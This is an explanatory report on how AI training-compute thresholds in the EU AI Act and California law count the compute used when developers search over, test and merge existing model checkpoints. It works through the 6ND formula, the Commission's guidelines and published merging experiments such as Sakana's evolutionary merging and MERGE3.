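# Counting training compute when AI models are made by searching over and merging existing checkpoints

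## What do compute thresholds count, and what are checkpoint search and recombination?

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, set in a law or regulation, used to classify AI models by how much computation went into training them. Depending on the law, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents or publish a safety plan.

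The method fits a model produced by one large training run. It fits less well when a developer tests or combines many saved versions of existing models and releases whichever result scores best. This work can improve a model with little or no ordinary training, and it is unclear how much of it a threshold on training operations should count.

### Weights, tokens, checkpoints and FLOP

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed structure called an architecture. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. In each training step, the software runs the model on a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token (the loss), calculates how changing each weight would affect the loss (the gradient), and adjusts all the weights slightly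 to lower the loss. Pre-training does this on an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller, more specialised body of text. The developer saves a copy of all the weights at intervals, and each copy is called a checkpoint.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. It is the total number of these operations over the whole of training, and is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, about 53,000 of these chips would need a week to perform 10^25 FLOP. In practice it takes longer,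 because language-model training usually reaches only 20 to 60 percent of a chip's rated speed, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its short title and one author with the earlier paper. Developers can also estimate the total without chip data, usually by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six.

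### Why lawmakers count training operations

The main reason is that, across many models, more training compute goes with lower loss (a relationship researchers call scaling laws), and lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. Training compute also has practical advantages over a direct measure of capability. Developers know roughly how many operations an expensive run will take before it starts, so duties can apply before release. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check how many ran, and for how long, without seeing the model or its data. Compute also costs money, which keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate the cost at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff.

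They also argue that training compute is hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. A score on a particular benchmark (a standard set of test problems) would be easier to manipulate. Of the advantages they list, this is the one that checkpoint search and recombination challenge most. The argument holds for a given architecture and training algorithm, but it does not cover a developer who leaves training as it is and tries to improve the model by other means.

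Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk, because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these links is tight. They consider it suitable as a first filter before closer evaluation. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They would still count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total and partly because downstream developers keep repeating it. European law counts cumulative compute, which includes fine-tuning and other work meant to enhance the model before deployment. Later developments give some support to this broader count. Erben and colleagues report that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and they point to the Chinese reasoning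 model DeepSeek-R1, whose developer spent roughly 20 percent of its compute after pre-training.

The two most important compute thresholds are in the EU AI Act and American state law. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model with cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capability or impact. The threshold in American state law is 10^26. California's SB 53, for example, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

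### From choosing a checkpoint to searching over recipes

The simplest form of search is choosing among existing checkpoints. For example, a developer might take twenty copies saved from one training run, test them all on the same problems, and release the one that scores highest. That copy's weights already existed, so the only new computation is the testing.

Averaging makes weights that no training run produced. Each weight of the new model is λ × a + (1 − λ) × b, where a and b are the corresponding weights of two checkpoints and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey from the Chinese company Tencent, Song and Zheng (2026) trace the idea to 2018 work in which averaging checkpoints from a single run produced models that generalized better to new data. Erben and colleagues say that averaging takes little compute and is already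 common in the development of frontier models.

The models in a merge can come from different training runs. A developer can take a model fine-tuned for mathematics and another fine-tuned for Japanese, called the parent models, and merge them into a single set of weights in the hope of getting both skills. Song and Zheng give two reasons why this works best when the parents descend from the same base model. First, networks trained from separate random starts may hold the same feature in different positions, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated features, whereas models fine-tuned from one base keep its ordering. Second, the fine-tuned models stay close to their base, and therefore to each other. Under standard assumptions, the loss of the averaged model exceeds the mean loss of its two parents by at most a constant times the squared distance between them.

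Most current methods subtract the base model's weights from each parent's to find what fine-tuning changed, then scale these differences and add them to the base. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in the mathematics model and 0.47 in the Japanese model. The changes are +0.06 and −0.03, and adding both in full gives 0.53, a compromise that may serve neither skill. TIES handles such conflicts by discarding the smallest changes, choosing one sign for each weight and averaging only the changes with that sign. Here it would keep the +0.06 and drop the −0.03. DARE deletes a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. The choice of parents, method and settings makes up a merging recipe.

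Layer stacking copies whole layers from different models, without changing the numbers inside them, and puts them one after another in a new, usually deeper, model. The source models need not be related in principle, but in practice most stacks fail because the layers receive input unlike any they were trained on. For example, a stack that Akiba, Shing and colleagues built from a standard recipe in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) scored zero on a test of Japanese mathematics. Existing models can also be the starting point for a mixture of experts, an architecture that sends each token through only a few of its component networks. "Recombination" covers merging, stacking and assembly as experts.

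In automated search, an algorithm chooses the merging recipe instead of a person. Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI merged one Japanese-language model and two mathematics models, each with 7 billion weights and descended from the base model Mistral-7B. Their simplest version had two settings per parent, six in all. An evolutionary algorithm generated a batch of recipes (nine, by the formula they used), built the merged model for each, scored it on a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, and then generated the next batch closer to the recipes that had scored well. The best merged model answered 52.0 percent of 250 separate test problems correctly, against 30.0 percent for the best parent and 35.2 percent for a merge of the same parents with settings taken from a guide. The researchers applied a similar algorithm to layer stacking. Choosing one of 64 layers, or none, for each of 60 places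 gives 65^60 possible sequences, so they fixed the order of the layers and had the algorithm choose only which to include and how much to scale the signal between them.

Later systems follow the same pattern with more settings. *Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the South Korean company VIDRAFT, describes a search over 14 settings, guided by measurements of which layers matter most for reasoning. It reports that a 27-billion-weight model with no gradient training after the merge scored 86.9 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. By the company's own figures, that is less than one percentage point above the model's stronger parent, so the result is better evidence that the technique is in use than that it achieves much at this level.

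### Search that leaves the weights alone

People also search without changing the model. They try hundreds of prompts and keep the one that works, sample many answers to a question and take the most frequent, or let the model reason longer before it answers. They may also use an ensemble, which keeps several models separate and either routes each question to one of them or picks among their answers. Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of an ensemble's members, reasoning that no parameters change.

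In practice, the two kinds of search differ in when they use compute. Sampling a hundred answers takes a hundred times as much compute at every use, and the benefit disappears when the user stops doing it. A search over merges happens once, before release, and the improvement stays in the weights for anyone who has the file. Song and Zheng note that if the parents share an architecture, the merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of them. The two kinds of search can overlap, because a developer can sample many answers and then train on the best ones, which changes the weights.

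### One released model, four items of compute

The Sakana experiment ran for 1,000 trials, each of which produced a merged model (a candidate) and scored it on 1,069 problems. The researchers kept the candidate with the highest score and trained none of the candidates. Suppose the researchers had also picked ten promising candidates, given each a short fine-tuning run, found that none beat the best untouched merge, and deleted them. Developing the released model would then have taken four separate items of compute.

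| Item | In the example | Relation to the released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the parents | Pre-training of the shared base model and the later training of three descendants | Every released weight derives from it |
| Testing the candidates | 1,000 candidates answer 1,069 problems each, about 1.07 million answers | Changes no weight, but decides which candidate the developer releases |
| Training candidates that are later rejected | Ten short fine-tuning runs | Changes weights, none of which the developer releases |
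| Final weight arithmetic | One merge of three models with 7 billion weights each | Produces the released weights without a gradient |

The amounts of compute differ enormously. Akiba and colleagues estimate that further training of the Japanese parent alone, on 100 billion tokens, took more than 10,000 hours of processor time. The final arithmetic takes one multiplication and one addition per weight per parent, or about 4 × 10^10 operations, which an A100 at its rated speed would finish in under a thousandth of a second. Repeating it for all 1,000 candidates would still add almost nothing to the total. Training rejected candidates can account for anything from none of the compute, as in the actual experiment, to most of it. In neural architecture search, an older technique that looks for better network structures, each candidate had to be trained before it could be scored, and Akiba and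 colleagues present avoiding that training as a main attraction of merging.

The parents' training is plainly training compute, although someone who downloads three finished models neither ran nor paid for it. The rejected runs are training by any technical definition, yet Erben and colleagues recommend ignoring discarded branches because nothing from them reaches the final parameters. Testing is the hardest to classify. It looks like ordinary evaluation, and the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act let developers exclude purely diagnostic evaluations, though they count the compute that trained the weights in a merge. But without the tests, a developer would have a thousand merged models and no idea which to release. In this experiment, the tests account for much of the gap between a merge with borrowed settings (35.2 percent) and the winner (52.0 percent).

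Models with 7 billion weights are far too small to come near either threshold, so this experiment had no legal consequence. But developers also use the same operations at scales where the law applies. Meta merged parallel training branches in developing its Llama 3 models, the largest of which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train, according to the figure used by Erben and colleagues. They also worry about overcounting. If a regulator adds up the full compute of every parent, a merger of two independently trained models could cross a threshold that neither crossed alone, without a matching gain in capability.

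## What does the standard formula for training compute measure when no gradient is taken?

The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 counts operations per weight per token, and four of them go into calculating gradients. Merging and testing models uses no gradients or training tokens, so D is zero and the formula gives zero compute no matter how long the search runs.

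### Where the six operations come from

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains how to count operations for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Nearly all of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which each weight is multiplied by an incoming number and the product is added to a running sum. With one multiplication and one addition per weight, running the model on text, called a forward pass, takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of weights.

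In training, a backward pass follows, computing gradients from the last layer to the first. For a weight w that received the input x, let g be how strongly the loss depends on the sum that w fed into. The software multiplies g by x to find how the loss depends on w, and adds the result to a total for all the tokens in the batch. It also multiplies g by w to find how the loss depends on x, and adds that result to a second total, which serves as g for the earlier layer that produced x. These two multiplications and two additions per weight come to 4N operations per token, so the forward and backward passes together take 6N.

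The number of tokens, D, is the number of text sequences in a batch, times the tokens in each sequence, times the number of training steps. Kaplan and colleagues' standard run had 512 sequences per batch, 1,024 tokens per sequence and 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens. Repeated text counts each time it is used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

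The formula leaves out the step that changes the weights, which takes only a few operations per weight, once per batch. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of about half a million tokens, so the passes before each update took about three million operations per weight. Almost all the compute that 6ND counts is used to work out which way each weight should move.

The annex to the guidelines applies the formula to a language model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

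C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The forward passes make up about 2.5 × 10^22 of this and the backward passes about 5.0 × 10^22. The total is less than a hundredth of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

### Where the formula needs correcting

The formula assumes that each weight is used in two operations per token and that other operations add little compute. The second assumption fails for long texts. Attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones, multiplies numbers from different tokens together, and these multiplications use no weights. Kaplan and colleagues put them at 2 × layers × context length × width operations per token in the forward pass, where context length is the number of tokens the model takes in at once and width is how many numbers represent each token. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² weights, so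 the usual 2N is about 24 × layers × width² operations per token. Attention increases that by a fraction of about context length / (12 × width).

For a model of width 4,096 and a context of 8,192 tokens, attention uses 17 percent as much compute as everything else. At 131,072 tokens, it uses 2.7 times as much. Few developers train mainly on texts of that length, so the simple formula still works well for most training runs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, with only about 5 percent of the training on sequences of 131,000. Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate for this model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

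The Commission's guidelines misstate Kaplan and colleagues' condition in a footnote. The original condition is that the model's width should be well above one twelfth of the context length. The footnote replaces width with the number of parameters. For a context of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000. Only very large models are that wide, but every modern language model has far more than 11,000 parameters and so meets the condition as printed.

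Researchers also define N differently. A model's embedding is a table of weights that turns each token into a list of numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes one difference between the two studies, which is that Kaplan and colleagues left these weights out, while the later Chinchilla study counted all parameters, as the Commission does. The choice matters most for small models. With Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has 6.4 million weights in the embedding and only 0.4 million elsewhere. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has 80 million in the embedding and 1.5 billion elsewhere.

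Looking up a row in the embedding table takes almost no computation, but the last layer, which turns the model's output back into a choice of token, multiplies by a matrix of about the same size. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that leaving this layer out undercounts operations by roughly 10 percent in the larger models it covers and 90 percent in the smallest. The error shrinks as models grow, and *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that 6N per token holds for larger models even when N excludes the embedding weights. For small models with long contexts, the formula also misses computation that depends on context length, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns against ignoring this combination of errors. Neither error changes the count much for a model near the legal thresholds.

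The formula needs a larger correction for mixture-of-experts models, because N has to be the number of weights active for each token. Training a model that has 100 billion weights but uses 10 billion per token takes 6 × 10^10 operations per token, a tenth of the result when N counts all the weights.

Freezing some of a model's weights, so that training doesn't change them, also reduces compute. The software no longer has to calculate how the loss depends on the frozen weights, but it still has to pass the gradient back through them to reach earlier layers. A frozen weight therefore takes four operations per token, according to Erben and colleagues. If a developer trains 1 billion weights of a 7-billion-weight model, each token takes 30 billion operations, compared with 42 billion when the whole model trains. The saving is larger if all the frozen layers come before the first trainable one,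 because the backward pass can then stop before reaching them, and their weights take only the two operations of the forward pass.

Models that use very low-precision numbers need less energy per operation, but not fewer operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could fall to as little as 0.16 for BitNet, a design with one-bit weights. They derive that figure from the energy each operation uses, so it is closer to a measure of electricity use than a count of operations. The Commission asks developers to count all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers.

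### What a search costs

The same counts give the cost of a search over merged models. At one multiplication and one addition per weight per parent, merging m parents with N weights each takes about 2mN operations. Methods such as TIES need a few more per weight. Testing the merged model takes only forward passes, at 2N operations for each token that it reads or writes. If a test involves T tokens in all, it costs about 2NT. A search over K candidates therefore costs about

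K × (2mN + 2NT) = 2KN × (m + T)

As the second form shows, merging three parents takes about as much compute as running the merged model on three tokens. A useful test uses thousands or millions of tokens, so in practice the compute for a search is close to 2NKT.

Suppose a developer merges four parents of 10 billion weights each, tries 500 recipes, and tests each result on a million tokens. Merging takes 4 × 10^13 operations in total and testing takes 10^19. The same 10^19 operations could train one such model on about 167 million tokens. That is a third of the 500 million tokens used in testing, because a forward pass alone uses a third of the compute of a forward and backward pass. Yet 6ND gives 10^19 operations for the training run and zero for the search.

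The zero applies only to the search, since the parents had training runs of their own, each with its own N and D.

Other kinds of search need small changes to the formula. Choosing among saved checkpoints involves no merging, so the compute is 2NKT. Stacking layers copies weights without arithmetic, but the candidates can differ in size, so the developer has to calculate 2NT for each one and add the results. With mixture-of-experts models, a merge works on all the weights, while a test uses only the active ones. The correction for long contexts also applies to tests, and it matters for models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

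### Between training and search

Some methods use gradients but spend much of their compute on forward passes. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Producing an answer takes 2N FLOPs per token, and training on it takes another 6N. If the developer trains on every answer, the total is 8N per token, and 6ND counts three quarters of it. If the model writes ten answers of equal length for each one it trains on, the total is 26N per trained token, and 6ND counts 23 percent. Neither total includes the compute used for scoring.

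AlphaGo Zero is an extreme example. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and before each move it explored many possible continuations with its neural network to find moves worth learning from. Erben and colleagues estimate that this exploration took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move, and that training on the move took 10^11. A count limited to the training passes would include less than 0.2 percent of the total operations.

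Direct preference optimisation has a much smaller gap. It trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and compares the model's probabilities for them with those of a frozen copy made before this stage. The frozen copy needs only forward passes, so the total compute is 6ND + 2ND. For Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, Erben and colleagues calculate about 5 × 10^20 operations on 150 million tokens. This figure excludes writing and rating the answers.

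Gradient-free optimisation changes the weights directly, without a backward pass. In one version, called an evolution strategy, the developer makes many copies of a model, adds small random changes to each, tests them all, and moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. Each copy takes a few operations per weight to make and 2NT to test, so the total is again close to 2NKT. The arithmetic is nearly the same as for a search over merging recipes, but an evolution strategy can adjust billions of weights, while a merging search may adjust only a handful of settings.

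It is unclear what D should be here. No token goes through a backward pass, so a developer could say that D is zero. But every test result helps decide how the weights change, which is roughly what training on data means. On that reading, D is KT and 6ND gives 6NKT, three times the actual compute. The factor of 6 is wrong for this method under either definition.

### Full passes or forward passes?

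The Commission's guidelines contain two versions of the general formula. Paragraph 131 defines training compute in prose as the number of full passes made during training times the number of operations in a full pass, where a full pass is a forward pass plus a backward pass. The formula printed directly below multiplies the number of *forward* passes by the number of operations in a full pass. The two versions agree in ordinary training, where every forward pass has a backward pass, but they give different results when some forward passes don't.

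| Procedure | Actual operations | Prose: full passes | Printed formula: forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on D tokens | 6ND | 6ND | 6ND |
| Direct preference optimisation on D tokens | 8ND | 6ND | 12ND |
| Ten answers written for each one trained on | 26ND | 6ND | 66ND |
| Search over K merges, T test tokens each | about 2NKT | 0 | 6NKT |

The search with 500 candidates actually uses 10^19 of compute, but the prose definition gives zero. The printed formula gives 3 × 10^19, but only if the tests happen "during training", which is doubtful when no candidate is trained.

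The prose version is very likely the one the Commission meant. It explicitly defines a full pass, and the standard 6ND formula in the next paragraph follows from that definition. Someone probably wrote "forward" instead of "full" in the printed line. Neither version would count a search correctly, so a developer would have to count forward passes at 2N per token. The guidelines allow this, because they present the formula as an example and let developers choose any method that is accurate enough.

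The July 2025 text was a draft that the Commission intended to adopt formally after translation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission's publication page now offers the guidelines in all 24 language versions. It lists no separate correction of paragraph 131, but the wording could still have changed in one of those versions.

### Counting chip time instead

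The other method in the guidelines starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Time is in seconds, and utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. In its guidelines, the Commission applies this method to an image model with 1 billion weights, whose developer reported 200,000 hours of chip time on NVIDIA A100s. Assuming a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50 percent, the Commission calculates about 10^23 FLOP.

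The hardware formula doesn't use N or D, and it counts a chip's operations the same way whether the chip was calculating gradients or running a model on test questions. Eight A100s that spend a week testing merged models at 30 percent utilisation perform about 4.5 × 10^20 operations, all of which count toward the estimate if the developer includes that week. Erben and colleagues consider this a main advantage of the method, since it also covers procedures like AlphaGo Zero's without a special formula for each.

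Developers commonly calculate utilisation by converting the number of tokens processed per second into operations. Each token counts as 6N operations in training but should count as 2N in a search, and using 6N there makes the estimate three times too high. A utilisation figure borrowed from an earlier training run can also mislead, because chips often run well below their training utilisation when a model generates text, as they have to read the weights from memory again for each new token.

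The method also has trouble separating different kinds of work. If the same chips train a model, test candidates and serve customers, the total does not show how much compute went to each. Erben and colleagues note that a developer might have to set aside separate chips for work that a rule treats differently. A developer also has no logs for chips that belong to someone else. A developer who merges three downloaded models can measure the search but not the parents' training, and one who pays another company to score candidates with its model cannot measure the scoring.

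Part of the chip time may go to repeated work. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. This technique is called gradient checkpointing, but it has nothing to do with saved copies of a model. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, both let developers leave out the repeated operations. The Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent.

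Experts disagree about which method to prefer. The Forum accepts both but considers the architectural formula more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation, because it is simple, works for any technique and reveals less about how a company trains its models. For a search, the case for the hardware method is stronger, since it at least records that the chips were running. The architectural formula leaves out the tests unless the developer adds a term for them.

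The two methods agree fairly well for ordinary training when both are available. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that a large gap could point to compute that a developer has left out. Only a large search could produce such a gap, because one that added 20 or 30 percent to the chip time would look like an ordinary disagreement between the methods.

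The Commission lets developers use either method, or any other, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30 percent of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore reporting a range from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24, which includes the threshold of 10^25. The Commission says it allows this margin because precise estimates are difficult to make, for example before training is complete. Allowing for imprecise estimates is different from allowing developers to leave out an item whose size they know. Still, a regulator who sees only the total could not detect a missing item much smaller than the margin, such as the search in the example above, whose 10^19 operations are about a millionth of the threshold.

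## How much compute does a search over checkpoints use, and what does it gain?

Published searches over merged models have used roughly 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, which is at most about a millionth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The gains were large when the parents had complementary skills, such as Japanese and mathematics, but only a point or two over simple averaging when the parents were versions of one general-purpose model. Search compute could grow a great deal if testing each candidate meant generating long answers, or if the search had far more settings to choose.

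### How evolutionary merging works

In the Sakana search described earlier, Akiba and colleagues gave each parent two settings. The density is the share of that parent's fine-tuning changes that the merge keeps, and the mixing weight is how strongly the merge adds them. An algorithm called CMA-ES draws the first batch of recipes at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0.5 for all six settings. Each merged model's fitness score is the share of the 1,069 problems it answers correctly. The algorithm then shifts the distribution towards the best-scoring recipes, stretches it in the directions where those recipes lay, and draws the next batch from it.

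An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The researchers translated the problems into Japanese from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English. They used problems from its test set because the mathematics parent models had already trained on its training set, and they left out the 250 test problems needed for the final test.

For the search over layers, the researchers laid out the 64 layers of two models in sequence and repeated them three times, so the algorithm had 192 places to switch on or off. The search ran for 100 rounds of 128 candidates, or 12,800 in all, and tested them on batches of 200 problems. Removing the scaling of the signal between layers from one finished model lowered its accuracy by more than 20 percent.

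### What the Sakana search gained

The search over mixing weights raised the score on the Japanese mathematics test from 30.0 percent, for the best parent, to 52.0 percent. Much of this gain came from making an existing skill usable in Japanese. One of the mathematics parents, WizardMath, scored 83.2 percent on GSM8K in English but only 18.4 percent on the Japanese test. In a later experiment, Akiba and colleagues found that a mathematics parent sometimes reasoned correctly but answered in English, which counted as wrong. The merged model's score was still well below WizardMath's score in English.

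The search over layers gained less, reaching 36.4 percent on its own. When the researchers used the 52.0 percent model as one of the two sources, the result scored 55.2 percent, only eight more correct answers out of 250 than that model. They also tried every pairing and order of the source models and reported the best result, so some of those eight answers may be luck. The average score on a broader set of Japanese tests fell from 70.5 to 66.2, about the same as the Japanese parent's.

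More detailed recipes, which gave different groups of layers their own settings, brought no notable improvement either. The researchers attribute this to having too few problems to score with. In the winning recipe, the three mixing weights were similar and added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them.

The researchers also fine-tuned each parent on the same 1,069 problems. The best of these models scored 43.2 percent, and fine-tuning often damaged general Japanese ability. Merging therefore gave a better result from the same data, but it used more compute. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights for three passes through 1,069 problems of about 270 tokens each would take around 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP. The search over merges took about 100 times as much, even though merging needs no training.

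### Reducing the cost of the tests

The compute total for the Sakana search comes from *MERGE3* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to make such searches possible on one consumer graphics card. Its first figure plots accuracy against "TFLOPs × 10^6", where TFLOPs means trillions of operations in total, although the abbreviation often means trillions per second. The Sakana search is at about 4 on this axis, or 4 × 10^18 operations. The candidates wrote about 1.07 million answers, and each token took 1.4 × 10^10 operations, so the total implies about 270 tokens per problem, including the question, which is a plausible length.

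MERGE3 reduces the number of problems that each candidate answers. It applies item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare people who answered different questions. The method assigns each model a set of abilities and each problem a difficulty and a set of required abilities. It then uses these values to predict the probability that the model will answer the problem correctly.

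Mencattini and colleagues estimate the properties of the problems from other models' existing results on a public leaderboard. They then have each parent answer the full set of problems once, to measure its abilities. They assume that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities. Each merged model answers only a small random sample of problems, which is enough to estimate the weights, and the method predicts its results on the rest. In the basic version, with 20 problems out of 1,000, 2 percent of the estimated score comes from real answers and 98 percent from predictions.

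The search itself had 25 candidates in each of seven rounds, or 175 in total. The researchers tried four sample sizes, and compared the results with Sakana's merged model under their own test conditions:

| Search | Problems per candidate | Candidates | Estimated time on one NVIDIA 4090 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's full search | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days | 49% |
| MERGE3 | 100 | 175 | 21 hours | 42% |
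| MERGE3 | 50 | 175 | 12 hours 20 minutes | 38% |
| MERGE3 | 30 | 175 | 10 hours 30 minutes | 38% |
| MERGE3 | 20 | 175 | 10 hours 15 minutes | 34% |

Mencattini and colleagues say MERGE3 uses 2 percent of the data and cuts the compute for fitness tests 50-fold, to 7.7 × 10^16 FLOP. These two figures seem to come from different runs. Two percent of the data is 20 problems, which would cut the number of answers about 300-fold. The 50-fold cut fits the run with 100 problems, about 10 percent of the data. That run needed 17,500 answers from candidates and perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 more from the three parents, which together are about a fiftieth of the original total.

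The MERGE3 paper also says that quality does not suffer, but its table shows a loss of 7 to 15 percentage points against the full search. The comparison isn't exact, because MERGE3 replaced one of Sakana's mathematics parents with another model. MERGE3 still did far better than its strongest parent (24 percent) and than standard merges with fixed settings (8 percent). *Model Merging* (2026), a longer work with a chapter on the method, more cautiously describes the saving as "up to" 50-fold and the accuracy as competitive.

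The times in the table also matter for compute estimates based on chip records. The full search would average less than a trillion operations per second over its 62 days, and an A100 at its rated speed could do the same arithmetic in under four hours. Cutting the number of problems from 100 to 20 only halves the time per candidate, from about 7 minutes to 3.5, so much of the time probably goes to building each merged model and loading it onto the card. These steps occupy the chip but involve almost no arithmetic, so a utilisation figure from ordinary training would be even less accurate here than for text generation alone.

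Song and Zheng report that Bayesian optimisation produces competitive merges while testing far fewer candidates than evolutionary search. It builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings, then uses that model to choose the most promising settings to test. It works best when the only settings are mixing weights. As search methods improve, a given gain may therefore need less compute.

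### Merging the leftovers of one development project

Most experiments on merging use small specialist models, but in *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them*, Khalifa, Tan and colleagues (2024) used 16 checkpoints of a model with 104 billion weights, from separate training runs at Cohere. Half came from fine-tuning on example answers and half from later training on people's preferences between answers. Developers usually discard most such checkpoints, because each is better at some tasks and worse at others. For instance, the checkpoints with preference training tended to follow instructions better but write worse code.

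The researchers gave each of the 16 checkpoints a mixing weight, with the weights adding up to one, and used CMA-ES to try 50 combinations. Each combination's fitness score was its average result on two or three benchmarks. They compared the highest-scoring combination with an equal average of all 16 checkpoints and with an equal average of the best checkpoint for each task.

| Benchmarks in the fitness score | Best single checkpoint | Best simple average | Search |
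|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and instruction following | 64.4 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| Coding and multistep reasoning | 40.5 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| General knowledge and instruction following | 50.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Coding, instruction following and mathematics | 69.9 | 70.7 | 72.1 |

The search improved on the best simple average by 0.6 to 2.0 points. In the second and third rows, averaging alone gave about 70 percent of the total improvement over the best single checkpoint, and the only search it needed was testing the checkpoints once.

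Khalifa and colleagues also tested the merged models on two benchmarks not used in the search, one for conversation and one for coding, with mixed results. In the first experiment in the table, the winner matched the best simple average on coding but scored slightly lower on conversation, at 8.07 against 8.38 out of 10. The search did no clear harm outside its targets, but its gains didn't reliably carry over to other tests.

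The best merges were hard to predict. One checkpoint had trained only on code and scored zero on multistep reasoning, because it answered every question with a program. The best merge for coding and reasoning still gave it a weight of 0.09, more than the 0.0625 it would have had if all 16 checkpoints were weighted equally. Searches over 8 or 16 checkpoints tended to find better merges than searches over 2 or 4.

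The researchers estimate that a search uses at most about 10 percent as much compute as one round of fine-tuning and preference training. Their totals, about 10^16 FLOP for the search and 10^17 for the training, are much too low because the formula 6ND needs the number of tokens, and they used the number of test problems for the search and the number of sequences for the training. If every test answer and training sequence had 500 tokens, the totals would be about 5 × 10^18 and 5 × 10^19. The 10 percent figure is right only if test answers and training sequences have the same average length. If the training sequences were longer, the percentage would be lower.

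### When more models and more training stop helping

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how much each additional parent contributes. They fine-tuned specialists in nine subjects from base models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights, built 10,506 merged models from them, and measured each one's loss on new text. The average loss closely followed this formula:

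loss = floor + A / (k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists in the merge, b is a small correction, and the floor and A depend on the size of the base model. The floor is the loss the merge would approach as the number of similar specialists grew without limit. Larger base models have lower floors.

The formula has this form because averaging k specialists keeps the changes to the base model that they all share and largely cancels the changes specific to each. The squared size of what remains of the specific changes is proportional to 1/k, and near the base model the extra loss is roughly proportional to that squared size. If b is zero, the second specialist lowers the loss by A/2, the third by A/6 and the sixth by A/30. In the experiments, five specialists gave about 85 percent of the improvement from nine, and six gave 90 percent.

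Differences between merges also shrink as specialists are added. For the model with 32 billion weights, Wang and colleagues added specialists in different orders, and the gap between the best and worst order fell from 0.086 with one specialist to 0.015 with eight. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because there are only nine ways to choose eight specialists out of nine. The choice of merging method also mattered little by then, with differences of 2 percent or less. A search gains only by finding a better candidate, so it has less to gain among merges of many models than among merges of a few.

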